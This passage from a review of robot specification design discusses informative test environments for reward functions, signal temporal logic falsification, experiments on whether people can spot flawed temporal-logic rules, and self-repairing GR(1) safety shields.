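An environment is informative when candidate cost functions that fit all the earlier evidence lead to different behaviour in it, so having the designer revise her function for such an environment tends to expose errors. Suppose two candidates both produce good driving on an empty road, but with a slow car ahead, one makes the robot overtake and the other makes it wait. The designer's revision will show which is closer to what she wants, and her present function may well be wrong there.

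In He and Dragan's experiment, a simulated car had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane motorway with two other cars and two traffic cones. Varying the starting positions gave about 274,000 environments for development, too many to check by hand. In tests with simulated designers, their method produced better reward functions than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Crowding was a poor guide to difficulty, and one nearly empty road exposed a reward function that made the car crash.

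They then recruited 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution. After ten minutes of practice with the reward features, the experts designed functions over four rounds with each method. He and Dragan scored the resulting driving with seven tests, which covered

- collisions with cars
- collisions with obstacles
- driving too fast
- driving too slowly or backwards
- harsh control
- leaving the road
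- entering the wrong lane.

Functions designed with the informative environments led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's behaviour in each proposed environment, and the car passed all seven tests in some of the cases they rated worst. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle. A search that only counted violations would have overlooked these problems, which a person could see at once.

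This is encouraging, because a person watching a whole trajectory can object to something that no feature measures. However, the program chooses environments by comparing different weights on the same six features, so it does not search for situations that matter only because of a seventh. The designer can add a seventh feature and have the program redo its calculations. The simulator contains only cars and cones, so the program also cannot show a pedestrian. He and Dragan warn that a robot may still fail in unanticipated ways if the real world differs drastically from the development environments.

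### Signal temporal logic and falsification

A search can be more direct if the designer has written an exact rule for it to break. *ManiGuard* used temporal logic for rules about the order of events, such as closing a jar before lifting it. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, give a rule for a robot crossing a field with an obstacle at (p_x, p_y):

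always, steps 0–100: not (|x − p_x| < 1 and |y − p_y| < 1)

and

eventually, steps 90–100: (|x| < 0.1 and |y| < 0.1).

The first part requires the robot to stay out of a square that extends 1 metre from the obstacle in each direction. The second requires it to come within 10 centimetres of the origin along each axis during the last ten steps.

STL also gives each trajectory a robustness score, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. Suppose that at its riskiest step the robot is 1.3 metres from the obstacle horizontally and 0.4 metres vertically. It is outside the square by 0.3 metres, so the first part of the rule scores 0.3. If the robot later comes within 4 centimetres of the origin along one axis and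 2 centimetres along the other, the second part scores 0.06. The whole rule takes the lower of the two scores, 0.06.

Falsification is the search for a trajectory with a negative score. A program runs the simulator repeatedly, adjusting conditions such as the wind, sensor noise and starting position to push the score down. If a gust reduces the horizontal distance from 1.3 metres to 0.9, the score falls to −0.1 and the program has found a counterexample. Scher and colleagues list S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI as common tools for this. The search can get stuck before it finds a failure that exists, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that the robot is safe.

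One counterexample also doesn't show how often the robot will fail. Scher and colleagues think a real robot is unlikely to be free of failures, so certification should rest on the probability of failure. Random testing estimates that probability slowly when failures are rare. Their method concentrates on sampling failures, but it requires the probability of each disturbance.

Neither kind of search tests whether the rule itself is correct. If the robot runs over a person standing three metres from the obstacle, the trajectory can still score 0.06, and the program does not prioritise finding this accident over any other trajectory with the same score.

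### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which is checking whether the specification is what people need. Falsification is a form of verification, so it can find optimisation errors, but only validation can find specification errors. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have done much less work on validation, and quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

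A proof of correctness does not remove the need for validation. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) discusses a system that translates natural-language instructions into temporal logic, then builds a plan guaranteed to satisfy the resulting formula. The guarantee covers the intended task only if the system translated the instruction correctly, matched its words to the right objects, and modelled the robot's actions accurately. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a task from demonstrations while excluding every behaviour that a stated safety property forbids. With this method, an underwater robot can learn to visit a shipwreck without touching coral, provided somebody has specified that it must avoid coral.

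Designers have little outside authority to check a specification against. Abouelazm and colleagues found in 2024 that none of the road vehicle standards they examined defined safety in a form suitable for designing a driving reward. Someone therefore has to read the specification and judge whether it is right.

### Can people spot a bad rule?

Researchers often recommend temporal logic on the grounds that people can read it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this kind of claim and found that none had tested it on anyone except the researchers themselves. They then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems.

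Participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to avoid stationary red players, reach a flag and bring it home. For each of 30 starting positions, each participant saw an STL specification for blue's movements and chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, no plan can meet it, or some plan that meets it loses.

Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, but half of the specifications in the full set were valid, so someone who approved every one could expect to score 50%.

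Participants mostly made the more dangerous error of accepting specifications that allowed blue to lose. They were usually right about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about these invalid ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, although a specification is safe only if every plan it permits is safe.

Writing the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who reported it were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly more confident when they were right. Thirteen is a small group, but reviewers are a poor safeguard if they are just as confident in their wrong answers.

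Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, tried to improve people's performance by making them work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game with only two answers, valid or invalid, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. One group only gave answers. The other two had to draw three winning trajectories before calling a specification valid, or one losing trajectory before calling it invalid. For one of the two drawing groups, software also checked that each drawing obeyed the specification.

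| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw trajectories, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw trajectories, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, excluding eight people who gave up and four who thought aloud for a separate analysis, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. Whether a specification was valid made no significant difference to accuracy this time, so the bias towards approval may depend on the task. But among the invalid specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with trajectories that obeyed the rule, since a person can draw three winning routes that obey it and still miss one that loses.

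One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for cases the designer did not foresee, or having software find them. The robustness score could help, because people may object to a trajectory that only just satisfies the rule. The score would probably expose a safety distance that is too short, but it would be less useful for finding an omission, since the robot can run over an unlisted person while satisfying the written rule by a wide margin.

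Both experiments used abstract games with a clear definition of winning, and most participants were new to the task. Professional reviewers might do better with practice and more at stake, but they would face longer specifications and vaguer aims.

### Asking about examples instead of formulas

People may find it easier to judge one event sequence than every sequence that a formula permits. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) build a formula from such judgments. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far, finds a sequence that one of them permits and another forbids, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable.

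In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point, the program's candidates include a looser rule, which requires only that a delivery come at some time after every pickup. The program has the user label a sequence in which the robot picks up twice and then delivers. The user rejects it, which rules out the looser rule. The program finds the intended rule after 16 labelled sequences, or 20 if the user gives no hint in words.

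Across 36 target rules, the program always found the right one when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial labelled sequences, it needed fewer than seven questions on average, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. But a script answered the questions, without errors or inconsistencies. The guarantee also requires the intended rule to be among the candidates. If the program's vocabulary contains only "pickup" and "deliver", its questions will never cover a robot that delivers a parcel by pushing someone aside.

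Other tools are meant to make the formula itself easier to check. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models to explain which part of a requirement each part of a formula represents, and discusses drawing the formula as a timeline. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes an editor that generates examples of what a formula means, which its developers found useful even though they had a background in logic. Plain English did not help Siu and colleagues' participants, so these aids need to be tested on people who have to catch a bad rule. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) also points out that the original requirement may itself need revision, in which case an accurate translation preserves the mistake.

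### Repairing a rule during operation

Some errors will appear only after deployment. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, let a system change its own specification when this happens. They start with a shield, a program that watches a learning agent's actions and replaces any that would break a rule. The rules are in GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic from which software can build a controller fairly quickly. A GR(1) specification has the form

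assumptions about the environment → guarantees by the system.

The main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. One guarantee is that the pump runs after the water gets high, and another is that it stays off after methane appears, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

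When a monitor detects a broken assumption, the system pauses the agent and weakens the assumption until it fits what just happened. Other software then checks whether any controller could still meet all the guarantees. If none could, the system weakens a guarantee as well. In the mine, it changes the first guarantee so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane.

The next table shows results after high water and methane began to occur together. Rewards closer to zero are better, and success means satisfying the repaired guarantees.

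| System | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent with fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with self-repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian failed despite having satisfied the constraints throughout training, which shows that an agent with a good training record can still fail once an assumption stops holding. They did better in the video game Seaquest, where a submarine's oxygen began to run out faster than the designer had assumed. Neither ever ran out of oxygen, but each earned only about a third of the reward of the agent with the repairing shield. The repair there kept the oxygen rule and relaxed some of the requirements to reach divers.

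Georgescu and colleagues prove that a repaired specification has four properties. Its assumptions allow the event that triggered the repair, and some controller can meet its guarantees whenever those assumptions hold. The new assumptions permit everything the old assumptions did, and the new guarantees permit everything the old guarantees did. The proof therefore shows that the new rules are consistent and achievable, but not that anyone would approve of them.

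In the mine, a different repair would have the same four properties. The system could keep the flooding rule and require the pump to stay off after methane only when the water is not high. The pump would then run in methane and risk an explosion. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the repair that the system chose. The success rate doesn't either, because it measures compliance with the repaired rules.

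The fourth property also means that a repair can relax a guarantee but never make it stricter. Relaxing a guarantee is appropriate when two rules conflict, but it cannot add a prohibition that the designer forgot. The monitor also cannot detect a danger for which the specification has no variable. If a second explosive gas enters the mine and the specification doesn't include it, the shield will detect no broken assumption and will let the pump run.

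An engineer could reduce the risk of a bad repair by deciding in advance which guarantees the system may weaken, and having it shut down safely if weakening those is not enough. Georgescu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the changes are written in readable logic, but the validation experiments suggest that people may approve a bad formula. It might be better to show the engineer a situation that the old and new rules treat differently, such as water rising in a mine full of methane while the pump stays off, and ask whether that is acceptable.
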